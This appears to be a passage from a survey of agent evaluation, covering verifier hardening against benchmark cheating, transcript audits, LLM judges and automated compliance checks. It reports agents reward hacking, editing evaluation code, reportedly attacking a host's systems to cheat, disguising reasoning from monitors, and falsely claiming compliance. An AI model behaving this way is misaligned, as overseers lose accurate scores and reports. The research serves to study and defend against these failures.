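Zeng and colleagues therefore separate the two before they repair anything. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Separate the verifier from the agent's workspace. The system runs the reference solution, records which files it produces, and copies only files of that kind from the agent's workspace to a fresh environment for grading.
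2. Search for faults. A "hacker" model reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task.
3. Repair the fault. If the hacker succeeds, a "fixer" model changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of files that the system copies. A reviewer rejects repairs that weaken the checks or change what the task requires.
4. Replay legitimate solutions. Every stored solution that replays correctly must still pass.
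5. Solve the task afresh. A model that has seen neither the verifier nor the reference solution must be able to pass honestly.

The system then attacks the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds. The last two steps guard against false fails, and neither is enough alone. In one task, a repair passed all 11 stored solutions, but a new solution failed because the system no longer copied a file it needed. The fixer then corrected the mistake.

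The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, to harden 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and then had stronger models attack them. The table gives Claude Opus 5's success rates per attempt:

| | Original | After separation only | After full hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with hints from published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's source visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
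| Legitimate solving | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation stopped most of the known attacks but hardly hindered an attacker who could read the verifier. Repeated search and repair helped more against that attacker, who still succeeded 63% of the time. This is a serious weakness for public benchmarks, whose verifier code may be online. Hardening protects much better if the code stays secret.

The repaired verifier rejected little legitimate work. The legitimate solve rate fell from 93.1% to 91.2%, which could be chance, since each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The fall could also include some false passes that the repaired verifier now catches, because nobody checked whether the work in these runs was complete. Without the review, replay and fresh solve, the legitimate rate dropped to 71.2%. On SETA, a larger set of automatically generated tasks, Opus 5's legitimate rate fell from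 95.3% to 90.3% even with those safeguards.

How much hardening changes an ordinary pass rate depends on how often agents try to cheat. If an agent tries to cheat on 10% of its attempts and succeeds as often as Opus 5 did without hints, it gets about seven false passes per 100 attempts with the original verifiers and about one with the hardened ones. If it never cheats, hardening can only fix or introduce errors in grading honest attempts.

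Luo and colleagues also check repairs by running ordinary agents on the repaired task and auditing their passes. In their case studies, a patch could block the recorded exploit but leave the same protected information available by another route. None of the attempts they examined reached that information after the final patches, but they repaired only three cases.

All these defences assume that the agent stays inside its test environment. Rogero describes agents that looked for other routes when developers blocked access to GitHub. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Hardening the verifier wouldn't have stopped that attack.

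### What transcripts add and where they fall short

A verifier that checks only the result can't show whether an agent fixed a bug itself or copied the fix. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should therefore also examine the log, which includes the agent's instructions, its actions and the grading.

Checking agents' logs can reveal scores that are too high or too low. In some cases, agents had looked up benchmark answers or changed the evaluation code. In others, missing tools or faulty grading had lowered scores. One scoring bug in HCAST understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On τ-bench's airline tasks, errors and ambiguities understated leading agents' pass^5 by nearly 50%. Logs can also reveal harm that a pass/fail result doesn't record, such as an agent refunding or charging a customer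 more than double the correct amount.

Auditors still have to decide what to count. Suppose an agent searches for a hidden answer, finds nothing and then solves the task honestly. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts failed attempts as long as the agent's commands show their purpose. Shao and colleagues wouldn't call the score misleading, because the search didn't affect it. Both decisions are reasonable, but the resulting rates aren't comparable. *OWE-Bench* deals with this by publishing the cases it counted and eleven borderline ones it left out.

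Even careful readers can disagree about whether a passing run is legitimate. In the study by Luo and colleagues, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 passing runs as legitimate, unearned or a deliberate violation, and agreed on 31. The study's automated judges matched all 31 agreed labels, but a judge's accuracy is hardest to establish on the eight disputed runs. METR found that gaming is sometimes easy to recognise because the model describes its strategy, but that other cases require familiarity with the task and a close reading of the code.

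Some gaming leaves little or no trace. An agent may write down a leaked answer it remembers, or write code that looks like ordinary optimisation but exploits a regularity in how the benchmark generates its data. To help researchers test detectors, METR (2025) assembled 10,919 agent transcripts that include both natural misbehaviour and misbehaviour that METR requested. A detector that works on these transcripts may still miss tricks that nobody thought to label.

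Rogero cites evidence that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach it to disguise that reasoning while it continues to cheat. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. The fall to 0% for GPT-6 Astra could therefore mean that the model has stopped gaming SWE-Bench Pro or that the auditors can no longer detect it. Rerunning the benchmark with the shortcuts removed would help distinguish these possibilities, because a score that depended on hidden gaming should fall.

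## Can language models judge what programmed checks miss?

Programmed checks can't assess whether a slide is readable or a summary is faithful to its source, and many tasks have no programmed checks. A language model can grade this kind of work. In recent studies, the better LLM judges agreed with people on roughly 80% to 95% of verdicts. But a judge can reach 90% agreement while missing most failures, and two judges with similar overall accuracy can give the same work scores ten points apart.

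### What the judge receives

An LLM judge receives the task, grading instructions and some record of the agent's run, which may include the transcript, screenshots, final answer and output files. A judge that reads only the transcript has to infer what a finished slide looks like, and one that gets only the last few screenshots may miss an earlier mistake. But a judge that gets everything has to find the few relevant images among dozens.

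Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge for web tasks, the Universal Verifier, that works in stages:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the task alone. In early versions, the model wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
2. The model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each.
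3. It scores every criterion twice, first from the agent's text and then with the screenshots. If the agent's claims contradict a screenshot, the screenshot decides.
4. It looks for side effects that no rubric would anticipate. One agent, for example, put a product in the shopping cart when the user had only asked about shipping costs.
5. It decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

Judging a run with 47 screenshots took 65 calls to a language model. Checking in this much detail can catch small fabrications, such as one agent's report that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, when the abstract the agent had opened gave 2.8%.

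### Rubrics, process scores and outcome scores

Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their improvement in agreement with people to better rubrics. The old rubrics often included phantom criteria, which are requirements the user never stated. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent failed with 5 points out of 9 under that rubric, but passed with 5 out of 6 under the new one.

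A rubric can also deduct points several times for one mistake. The Universal Verifier avoided this in a task where an agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducted points for the wrong name but not for the lookup.

These points make up the process score, which measures how well the agent carried out the task:

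$$r_{\text{process}} = \frac{\text{points earned on applicable criteria}}{\text{points available on applicable criteria}}.$$

A criterion such as "report the price of a window seat" applies only if a suitable flight exists. The outcome score is pass or fail, based on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If a login page blocks the agent and the agent reports this clearly, it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The seven impossible tasks that Dong and colleagues found are similar cases.

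Grading an agent on process rather than outcome can change its pass rate a great deal. On the WebTailBench benchmark, a GPT-5 agent succeeded on 63.5% of tasks when graded on process and 39.9% when graded on outcome. The process score is more useful for diagnosing an agent, but a customer who needs a booking cares about the outcome.

### When 90% agreement hides a poor judge

Suppose people accept 90 of 100 runs, and a judge gives these verdicts on the same runs:

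| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **People accept** | 88 | 2 |
| **People reject** | 8 | 2 |

The judge agrees with people on 90 runs but catches only two of the ten failures. A judge that accepted everything would also reach 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the matches that luck alone would produce. If people accept a share $p_H$ of the runs and the judge accepts a share $p_J$, chance agreement is

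$$p_e = p_H p_J + (1-p_H)(1-p_J).$$

When the two actually agree on a share $p_o$ of the runs, kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, chance agreement is $0.90 \times 0.96 + 0.10 \times 0.04$, or 86.8%, so kappa is only $0.032/0.132$, or 0.24. If people and the judge had each accepted half of the runs, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

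Kappa can also be low even when verdicts almost always agree, if one verdict is very rare. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) ran the same judges repeatedly on the same texts. On one question their verdicts agreed 99.8% of the time, yet a version of kappa for repeated ratings was 0.523. It is therefore safer to report kappa together with how many successes a judge rejects and how many failures it accepts.

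### Error rates on web tasks

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges on 140 runs that in-house experts had labelled. The table gives the results for outcomes:

| Judge | Underlying model | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 44% | 10% | 0.43 |
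| WebJudge | o4-mini | 33% | 22% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 57% | 7% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 32% | 1% | 0.64 |

Switching the earlier judges to a newer model made them stricter but not much more accurate overall. The Universal Verifier's design made more difference, and nearly every run it accepts is a real success.

The Universal Verifier's pass rates can still be inaccurate. If an agent actually succeeds on 60% of tasks, the Universal Verifier's error rates imply a pass rate of about 41%, while those of WebVoyager's original judge imply about 64%. The weaker WebVoyager judge comes closer because its false passes roughly offset its false failures, but about 28% of its passes are false, compared with about 1% of the Universal Verifier's.

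These figures probably overstate how well the Universal Verifier performs, because Rosset and colleagues also used the 140 runs to tune it. In another test, outside annotators labelled 106 runs, first without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdicts and then after seeing them. Rosset and colleagues conclude that it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but their main comparison uses the second set of labels. On the first set, its kappa on outcomes was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators, and it rejected 62% of the runs that people had accepted.

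The later labels may still be more accurate. Annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure after the Universal Verifier had flagged a problem. In one case, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator had trusted the agent's careful filtering and overlooked a cheaper car in the same results. But some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, and the study can't distinguish those changes from real corrections.

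### A judge and programmed checks on the same runs

In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) graded the same runs with programmed verifiers and an LLM judge. They built 65 artificial websites that log every request an agent sends. The programmed verifiers check this log for the required actions, while the LLM judge gets the log, screenshots and a rubric.

On 549 constructed cases, the programmed verifiers were right 98.9% of the time and the judge 98.2%. These cases were easy, because each was a human demonstration, a demonstration cut short or an empty run. On real runs by ten agents built on small open models, the judge matched human labels on 92.2% of outcomes (kappa 0.84) and the programmed verifiers on 88.9% (kappa 0.77). Agreement between two people who labelled the same runs had a kappa of 0.86.

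The human audit covered only 120 of the 3,689 runs. The two graders disagreed on 6.9% of all runs, so a simple random sample of 120 would have contained only about eight disagreements. Pham-Dinh and colleagues instead sampled according to the graders' verdicts and weighted the results to represent all runs. The judge's 3.3-point lead comes entirely from the runs where the graders disagreed, and implies that the judge was right on about three quarters of them. This is modest evidence that a judge can beat programmed checks on web tasks, but the lead could have changed considerably if a few runs had been labeled differently.

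### Which criteria are hard to judge?

Judging office work often requires opening files. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 24 investment-banking tasks with 2,464 criteria. Two bankers graded each criterion in the finished spreadsheets, presentations and documents. They agreed on 92.1% of criteria (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the rest. Agents had met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge that always answered "met" would have been right that often.

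The judges had different access to the finished work. AutoRubric reads only the transcript. Archipelago receives text extracted from the changed files. Agent-as-a-Judge opens files with its own tools, following a set procedure. Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, works in a copy of the agent's environment and chooses which files to open and what code to run. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts with the same underlying model, Gemini 3 Flash:

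| What the judge has to check | AutoRubric | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | Gandalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated figure matches its source | 5.9% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 4.8% |
| A required section or file is present | 7.0% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| A calculated figure is correct | 11.8% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 7.0% |
| The work follows accounting conventions | 16.2% | 13.0% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| A value matches across sheets or files | 14.1% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 15.4% |
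| Layout, fonts and colours are right | 17.0% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 16.1% |
| All criteria | 11.1% | 10.3% | 18.5% | 9.2% |

All four judges were fairly good at checking a single figure or finding a required section. They were worse at judging appearance and tracing a value from one file to another. Access to the files seems to have helped with calculations and accounting, but it didn't guarantee accuracy. Agent-as-a-Judge could open the files and still did much worse than AutoRubric, which couldn't. The judges differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. AutoRubric's transcripts also contain the commands that created the files, which may explain why it did so well without opening the files.

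The results were different on 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as sending messages and managing a calendar. Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% of criteria, AutoRubric on 7.6%, and Archipelago on 21.8%. A transcript records that an agent sent a message, but text extracted from files may not show it.

Grading an agent's run can cost more than producing it. AutoRubric sent the whole transcript again for every criterion, so grading the 24 banking runs cost about $81, while producing them had cost about $14. Gandalf graded many criteria in one session and cost about $10.

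### From single criteria to a score for the whole task

The banking rubrics have a median of 104 criteria. At Gandalf's overall error rate, a typical rubric contains nine or ten wrong verdicts. These may roughly cancel out if the score is the share of criteria met, but if a pass requires every criterion, a single wrong rejection fails the work. Gandalf rejected 6.8% of the criteria that people considered met. If its errors were independent, flawless work would pass all 104 criteria less than once in a thousand attempts. Real errors cluster, but these judges are still far too inaccurate for a pass to depend on meeting every criterion.

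Changing the judge's underlying model can also change the score. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf judged 66.4% of the criteria met, almost exactly the bankers' figure. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it judged only 56.4% met on the same work. Dücker and colleagues' main accuracy measure, based on how well a judge identifies unmet criteria, was nearly the same for both models (0.864 and 0.849 on a scale from 0 to 1). GPT-6.1 Sol missed fewer faults but rejected more sound work. Switching a leaderboard's judge from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-6.1 Sol could therefore lower scores by ten points even if the agents hadn't changed.

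### Checks that a language model writes

A language model can also write a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Such a check takes little compute to rerun, and people can inspect its code. In Veritas, Zhang and colleagues' system, a coding agent writes the check from the task and its starting environment, without a reference solution or any attempts at the task to test the check on.

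The agent gets a list of the evidence the check will receive, a library of 19,603 domain rules, and nine principles for writing checks. One principle is to make each condition as loose as it can be while still separating right from wrong. The instructions also prioritize the state of the database over the transcript.

Zhang and colleagues compared these checks with official verdicts, not human ones, on tasks whose official verifiers had passed their own audit. Counting missing verdicts as errors, Veritas reached a kappa of 0.79 on τ²-bench and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. The best of seven ordinary coding harnesses, using the same model, reached 0.73 and 0.39. The researchers designed Veritas on the τ²-bench tasks and added Terminal-Bench only after fixing the design, so the Terminal-Bench figure is probably the better guide to unfamiliar tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the Codex harness did better than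 Veritas on all three programmatically scored benchmarks with enough results to compare.

The generated checks mostly erred by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checks accepted 45% of the reference solutions. If they accepted agents' correct work at the same rate, a perfect agent would have a pass rate of 45%. Giving the model more information can make this worse. When Zhang and colleagues removed the nine principles but kept the evidence list and the rules, kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, because the model wrote more conditions and rejected more correct attempts.

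Official verifiers tend to make the opposite mistake and accept incomplete work, so comparing the two could help a reviewer find faults in either. But most of the attempts in this test were constructed, for example by removing one line from a reference solution, so the results may not hold for agents' real mistakes.

### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

A judge that gives different verdicts on the same work adds noise to every score. Shergadwala measured this by having four models judge 320 generated human-resources texts, 90 times each. The verdicts were stable, even on questions of tone, with agreement between runs averaging more than 99%.

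The stated reasons were much less stable. When a judge checked whether a performance review stayed within 200 words, its most common word count appeared in only about 19% of its explanations. The verdict could stay the same because a text of 150 words passes whether the judge counts 140 or 165. Reasons were over 90% stable when the judge had to find specific items in the text, such as project examples. Shergadwala recommends using code for anything it can count or match, and language models for meaning and style.

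These judges were older models run with their randomness setting at zero, and they graded short texts against a fixed rubric. Judging an agent's run leaves more room for variation. Rosset and colleagues reran the Universal Verifier with identical prompts, and its kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71. They attribute the spread to randomness in how the model wrote the rubric, so fixing the rubric in advance should remove some of it. Stability is also no evidence of accuracy, since a judge that accepts every run gives the same verdicts each time.

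### Why nine judges may carry only two votes

Averaging several judges reduces random error, but much less if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of judges has correlation $r$. The average of $n$ judges then has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

Independent judges would achieve the same variance with only

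$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

members, the number of effective votes. With $r = 0.44$, for example, nine judges carry $9/4.52$, or about two, effective votes. Adding more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed $1/r$, or about 2.3. The formula applies exactly to averages of scores and only roughly to majority votes, but the problem is the same, as Iyengar's judges showed on mathematics problems.

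Judges and programmed checks also seem to make some of the same errors. In the study by Pham-Dinh and colleagues, the judge was wrong on 7.8% of runs and the programmed verifiers on 11.1%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.9% of runs. But they disagreed on only 6.9% of runs, which implies that both were wrong on about 6.0%. Their errors therefore have a correlation of about 0.6, so the two graders together count as about 1.2 effective votes. The estimate is rough because it relies on the small human audit, and some of the apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

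One likely cause is that both graders use the same log of requests. On these figures, human reviewers who checked only the runs on which the graders disagree would catch less than a quarter of the judge's errors.

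## Which compliance rules can an automated check settle?

An automated check can settle a compliance rule when the answer follows from recorded facts by a fixed procedure, such as comparing two dates. It can't settle whether a conflict of interest is material, because someone has to interpret "material". Many rules contain both kinds of condition, so developers have to decide which parts of a rule to automate.

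Compliance differs from task success partly in who writes the requirements. A benchmark's developers choose their own criteria and can drop one that proves hard to check, but a bank has to follow the regulator's rules, including the vague ones. Compliance also applies to each action. Rhodes (2026) points out in *Not Self-Decidable* that a firm has to show that a particular recommendation on a particular account satisfied the rule, which an agent's good average record doesn't show.

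An agent can also finish a task but break a rule along the way. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) audited 1,368 runs of τ²-bench's retail tasks for violations of rules that the benchmark doesn't score. In 17 runs, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those runs got full marks. These breaches were fairly harmless, since the agent had only opened the product catalogue. But in two other runs with full marks, the agent changed an address without first getting confirmation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls violations like these address changes silent, because the tool carries out the forbidden change and returns no error.

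### Scoring what the agent must not do

Some benchmarks now check for forbidden results as well as required ones. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in fictional companies with files, email and other services. Each of the 65 tasks comes with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Programs check for 592 expected outputs, such as a ticket assigned to the right person, and 232 incorrect behaviours, such as sending an email that the agent should not have sent. In one task, the agent must add three exit interviews to a calendar that already has 283 events. The calendar must end up with exactly 286, so an agent that also adds an unrequested meeting fails.

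An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. The best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of attempts in July 2026. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubles the leading configurations' scores. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, rises from 21.9% to about 46%.

Whether a missed criterion is acceptable depends on which one it is. One handbook requires a manager's approval for any item over $5,000. Opus 4.8 found that a junior analyst had approved his own $7,500 expense, but mistook him for the finance controller and cleared the item. Each task has about 13 criteria, so an attempt can meet over 90% of them and still fail to apply the control that the rule exists to enforce.

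The agents' reports didn't reveal these failures. Nearly every failed attempt that Panavas and colleagues examined ended with the agent claiming it had followed the handbook. For instance, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a request to an insurer even though the lab result was one day past its six-month limit. It never opened the lab file, but it reported that it had followed procedure strictly.

A single strict score doesn't show whether an agent failed by taking a forbidden action or by leaving work unfinished. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) reports the two kinds of failure separately for tasks that involve customer records. On tasks with prohibitions, agents passed all the prohibition checks in 91.2% of attempts but passed every check in only 66.8%. On tasks without prohibitions, they passed every check in 82.1%.

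Agents broke a prohibition in 8.8% of attempts. Another 24.4% failed only because agents got some required part wrong. Adding the prohibition checks therefore lowered the pass rate on these tasks by at most 8.8 points. The rest of the difference from 82.1% must have another cause, such as harder tasks. The 91.2% pass rate on the prohibition checks also means little by itself, because an agent that does nothing passes all of them.

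A policy can also make a task impossible. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents under security policies, the strictest of which can forbid an action the task needs. The researchers therefore replayed each reference solution under the strictest policy and tried to write a compliant solution when the original failed. Without a step like this, an evaluator could mistake an impossible task for an agent's failure to comply.

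Many existing benchmarks don't label whether an agent complied with each policy. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) had to relabel τ³-bench and ClawsBench because their annotations covered only task outcomes and some safety requirements.

### One rule, two kinds of condition

Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. An automated check can determine whether the firm met the deadline from two timestamps and a list of public holidays. Materiality depends on how much the conflict could matter to the client, and no fixed procedure can determine that.

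Rhodes calls each separate condition in a rule a predicate. A predicate is decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation, and otherwise it needs judgement. This distinction doesn't depend on difficulty. Counting business days across several countries' holidays is tedious but decidable. Whether a conflict is material requires judgement, even when the answer is obvious to anyone who reads the file.

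The consequences of sorting a condition wrongly depend on the direction of the error. If a developer uses code to judge materiality, the code might clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict at all, and nothing in the verdicts would reveal the mistake. Rhodes calls this over-claiming. If the developer uses a language model to check the deadline, the firm pays for a model call to compare two dates. Rhodes calls this under-claiming, and the expense is at least visible on the bill. As with long rubrics, the more conditions a rule has, the less likely they are all to be handled correctly.

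### Can a language model sort the conditions?

People can sort a few dozen conditions by hand, but a regulated firm may face thousands and may want a language model to sort them. Rhodes tested this on 832 predicates. Some came from benchmarks whose criteria clearly either suit a program (a word limit, for example) or need a judge. Others came from the EU AI Act, guidance by the US financial regulator FINRA, and the rules of a deployed credit agent. The rest were synthetic. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) labelled each predicate as decidable or needing judgement.

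Cohen's kappa between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on the 231 predicates from regulatory text. GPT-4o labeled 41 of these predicates decidable, while Llama labeled 145 decidable, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. The two models gave the same label to 53% of the predicates, for a kappa of 0.20. They seem to have ranked the predicates similarly but applied very different thresholds for calling one decidable.

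The table shows the models' errors against Rhodes's reference labels. Some of the figures are calculated from his other results.

| Model | Regulatory text: judgement called decidable | Regulatory text: decidable called judgement | Agent rules: judgement called decidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

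GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulatory text and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules, so a firm couldn't pick a safe model in advance. All four models over-claimed more on the agent's rules than on regulatory text. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they name database fields, such as `customer_consent_logged`. This shared error also weakens the remedy of trusting code only where every model agrees. When all four models called a predicate decidable, they matched the reference label 97% of the time on regulatory text but only 83% of the time on the agent's rules.

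The figures for agent rules are uncertain, however. Only 24 of those 73 predicates count as needing judgement, and the credit agent's developers had marked 20 of the 24 for grading by both code and a judge. Counting these 20 as judgement is defensible because code alone would leave part of each condition unchecked, but a model that classifies one as decidable is at least partly right. Only four predicates needed judgement alone, and GPT-4o got three of them wrong.

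More detailed instructions made the models agree, but often on the wrong answer. Rhodes gave them a decision procedure with worked examples, which made them unanimous on 71 regulatory predicates they had previously disputed. Their consensus was right on 57.7% of these predicates, while calling all 71 decidable would have been right on 74.6%.

### Checks on fields the agent cannot write

Since the models couldn't sort the conditions reliably, Rhodes built a procedure that tests the check itself, called COVER. A predicate on which all four models agree goes first in the queue, but their agreement isn't enough to admit it. A model then writes a check that reads named facts from the record of the agent's action and applies a coded rule to them. COVER admits the check only if it passes four tests:

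- the check doesn't simply hand the whole question back to a language model;
- it reads fields that the surrounding system records and the agent cannot write;
- its verdict changes when someone changes a relevant field;
- its verdict stays the same when someone rewords the record without changing the facts.

Otherwise the condition goes to a judge. The second test matters most for a rule like "do not set `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent". The agent writes that field itself, so a simple lookup would only confirm that the agent had claimed to have consent, and the agents in *HANDBOOK.md* often claimed compliance falsely.

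Rhodes first tried a simpler test, which admitted a check if it agreed with a language model's verdicts on new cases. This identified checks that reproduced the model's verdicts, including any mistakes, but those checks were no more likely to involve decidable conditions.

COVER's measured benefit is small. On the credit agent's rules, unanimity alone admitted 41 predicates, seven of them wrongly. COVER rejected five of those seven, but it admitted only 20 predicates in total, three of them wrongly. Keeping 20 of the 41 at random would have removed three or four of the seven wrong ones on average. On the half of the data that Rhodes had set aside, COVER was right on nine of the ten predicates it admitted and unanimity on 17 of 19, which is nearly the same rate. A check can also pass all four tests while covering only part of its rule. One of the credit agent's obligations has three clauses,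 and the generated check tested only one.

A language model assigned the study's reference labels for the regulatory text, so the error rates in the table depend on the accuracy of those labels, although the low agreement between models doesn't. On 53 FINRA rules labelled by one person, agreement between models was similarly low (0.34 to 0.48), but all of them erred towards caution. The four models are several generations old, and the only reasoning model Rhodes added was a small open one, which over-claimed even more. Rhodes is the sole author and works for Confidential Core AI, a company in this field. The results are a good reason to test how a model sorts rules before relying on it, but they don't establish how well current models would do.

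If code can decide whether an action breaks a rule, it can enforce the rule during the task as well as grade the agent afterwards. *Reason Less, Verify More* tests gates that check a proposed action against the recorded state and block it if it breaks a rule. A gate prevents that action, but the agent may still fail to find a permitted way to finish the task. Gates also add little where the tools already reject forbidden requests.

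### Twenty-four altered dossiers

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, September 2026) compares language models and code on evidence with known defects. It presents EvidenceNet, a system that decides whether a change to a computer network has worked. After the change, EvidenceNet collects readings from the routers into a dossier and records the source and time of each reading.

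In one experiment, the researchers prepared 27 dossiers whose contents looked satisfactory but which came from the wrong router, belonged to another request or were out of date. A method that checked only the contents accepted all 27, while coded checks on source and time rejected them all. This supports Rhodes's emphasis on fields the agent can't write, because the defects could be detected only from records made by a trusted part of the system.

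The next experiment used defects that were visible in the dossier itself. The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each, with one defect per version: an outdated snapshot, output from an undeclared command, a reading that a later one contradicted, or a monitoring summary presented as raw router output. Two LLM verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every dossier three times and accepted all of them each time, including the 24 altered ones. A rule-based checker accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected the 24 altered ones.

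The researchers wrote that checker in advance for these four defects, so its perfect score mostly confirms that it worked as intended. Even so, the result favours using code to detect defects that people can describe precisely. A coded rule takes almost no compute and catches the defect every time, whereas the language models missed plainly visible defects.

The experiment provides no evidence that code would catch a defect nobody has thought of. EvidenceNet's own coded checks had no rules for the four defects, so they had already passed the same 24 dossiers. The experiment also doesn't show that a language model would do better on unfamiliar defects. Zhang, Huang and Qiu acknowledge that testing this would require new kinds of evidence with independent labels. Their two verifiers may also be weaker than the leading models, and the 24 dossiers came from only six situations.

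### Regulation as executable checklists

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about using code for legal rules. Its system converts each provision of a law into a small program that encodes when the provision applies, what counts as compliance, and how the result affects other provisions. GPT-5 writes the program and a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A verification step then scores the result and returns it for correction, for up to ten rounds.

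For each case, the system splits the questions by who was responsible, what they had to do, when and where. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers them from the facts of the case, and the program combines the answers into a verdict.

In one case, a Korean agency gave facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not publish the details until October 2021. A language model working without the checklist classified the agency as compliant because it had published the details. The law requires that people be able to look up such information at any time, so the checklist included whether the agency had already disclosed it in June 2020. The program correctly found a violation.

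The next table gives the results on three laws. F1 combines recall (the share of real violations found) and precision (the share of reported violations that were real) on a scale from 0 to 100. The precision figures are approximate because they are calculated from F1 and recall.

| Law | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 of the next-best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 84.5% | about 98% | 90.7 | 87.6 |
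| GDPR (EU data protection law) | 74.7% | about 52% | 61.2 | 57.8 |
| PIPA (Korean data protection law) | 80.0% | about 42% | 55.3 | 43.0 |

The system did better than the alternatives on all three laws, but its accuracy fell sharply on the more complex ones. On PIPA it missed a fifth of the violations, and more than half of the violations it reported were false alarms. A system with these error rates could still be useful for choosing which cases a lawyer should read first, but not for clearing a case without review.

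The checklists made a weak model much more accurate, but the full system only slightly outperformed strong models working without it. On a task about US telemarketing rules, Qwen2.5-7B alone was right 44.6% of the time, while the full system was right 92.0% of the time and GPT-5 without the system 90.7%. On a US tax task, the full system scored 82.7%, and the best model without it, GPT-5 Mini, scored 81.3%.

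Kim and colleagues' program applies the law's logic the same way each time, but a language model still decides whether each condition holds. They don't claim to have made every legal condition decidable. In another Korean case, a company notified people soon after it received the results of an investigation. But the law requires notice without delay, and that duty had begun four months earlier, when the police first reported the breach. Code can calculate the delay only after a person or model decides which event started the duty.

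The verification step also doesn't prove that the program keeps the statute's meaning. F1 on PIPA fell by 16.3 points when the system ran for 14 rounds, so more rounds weren't always better. Kim and colleagues chose the limit of ten using results on the same three laws, which probably inflates the scores a little. The PIPA cases are GPT-5 summaries of the regulator's past decisions. Real case files contain more irrelevant detail and are probably harder.

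### Rules stricter than the people they serve

Coded rules can also be too cautious. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) tested three rule engines and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, on 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. Each system could allow an action, deny it or send it to a person for review. Two people independently labelled the cases and agreed on every one.

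The rule engines matched the human labels on 80% of cases and Gemma on 97.3%. None of them allowed an action that the human labelers would have denied or reviewed, but with only 70 such actions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. Each rule engine made all its errors by sending acceptable actions to a person for review. It did this for 30 of the 80 acceptable actions, while Gemma did it for one.

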